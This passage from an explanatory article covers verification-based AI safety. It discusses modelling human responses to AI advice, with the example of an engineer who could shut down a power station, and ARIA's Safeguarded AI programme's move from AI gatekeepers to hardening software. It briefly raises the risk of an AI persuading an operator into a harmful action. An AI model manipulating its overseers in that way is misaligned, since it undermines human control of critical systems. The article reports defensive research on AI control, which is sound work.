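Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as able to respond in any of a set of ways, and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This avoids predicting what a particular person will do, but the set is hard to choose. Suppose an AI sends advice to an engineer who can shut down a power station. If the model allows the engineer to respond in any way, it includes an unjustified shutdown after even a harmless message, so the verifier can never approve advice. If the model excludes that response, somebody has to show that no message could provoke it.

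The approach can work if safety does not depend on how the person responds. The power station's own controls, for instance, might block any shutdown that would endanger the grid. The designers could also let the AI send only a plan in a fixed format that prevents persuasion. Restricting what people and AI systems can do to each other is easier than predicting human behaviour, but it also rules out many of the conversations that make AI useful. The same critic asked how much economically valuable work would remain, and nobody has a good estimate.

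### ARIA's programme in 2026

ARIA has supported this research since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed at first. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper that verified its actions. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine British research teams working on applications.

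In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. General AI models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann later succeeded Dalrymple as director. In May 2026 she published new aims, explaining that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society's most important systems harder to attack, starting with software.

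ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives another reason for the change. The original plan assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI systems openly available, which turned out to be wrong. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems that have to go through it, while secure software also protects its users from other AI systems. ARIA therefore dropped the planned second phase of work on physical applications but let existing projects finish. The team on one of these projects interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

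ARIA then gave £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code used on millions of Android devices. Ammann's call for proposals asked teams to work in eight-week sprints, with independent attackers testing the results of each. The attacks could expose mistakes in the specifications and assumptions that a proof checker would never find.

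There is some evidence that AI can do this kind of work. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original data. That specification fits in a sentence, but the specification for a web browser or an operating system would be far longer. As of early December 2026, ARIA's programme page listed no results from the eight projects. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann has not decided whether AI will have improved enough by then to justify another round of applications beyond cybersecurity.
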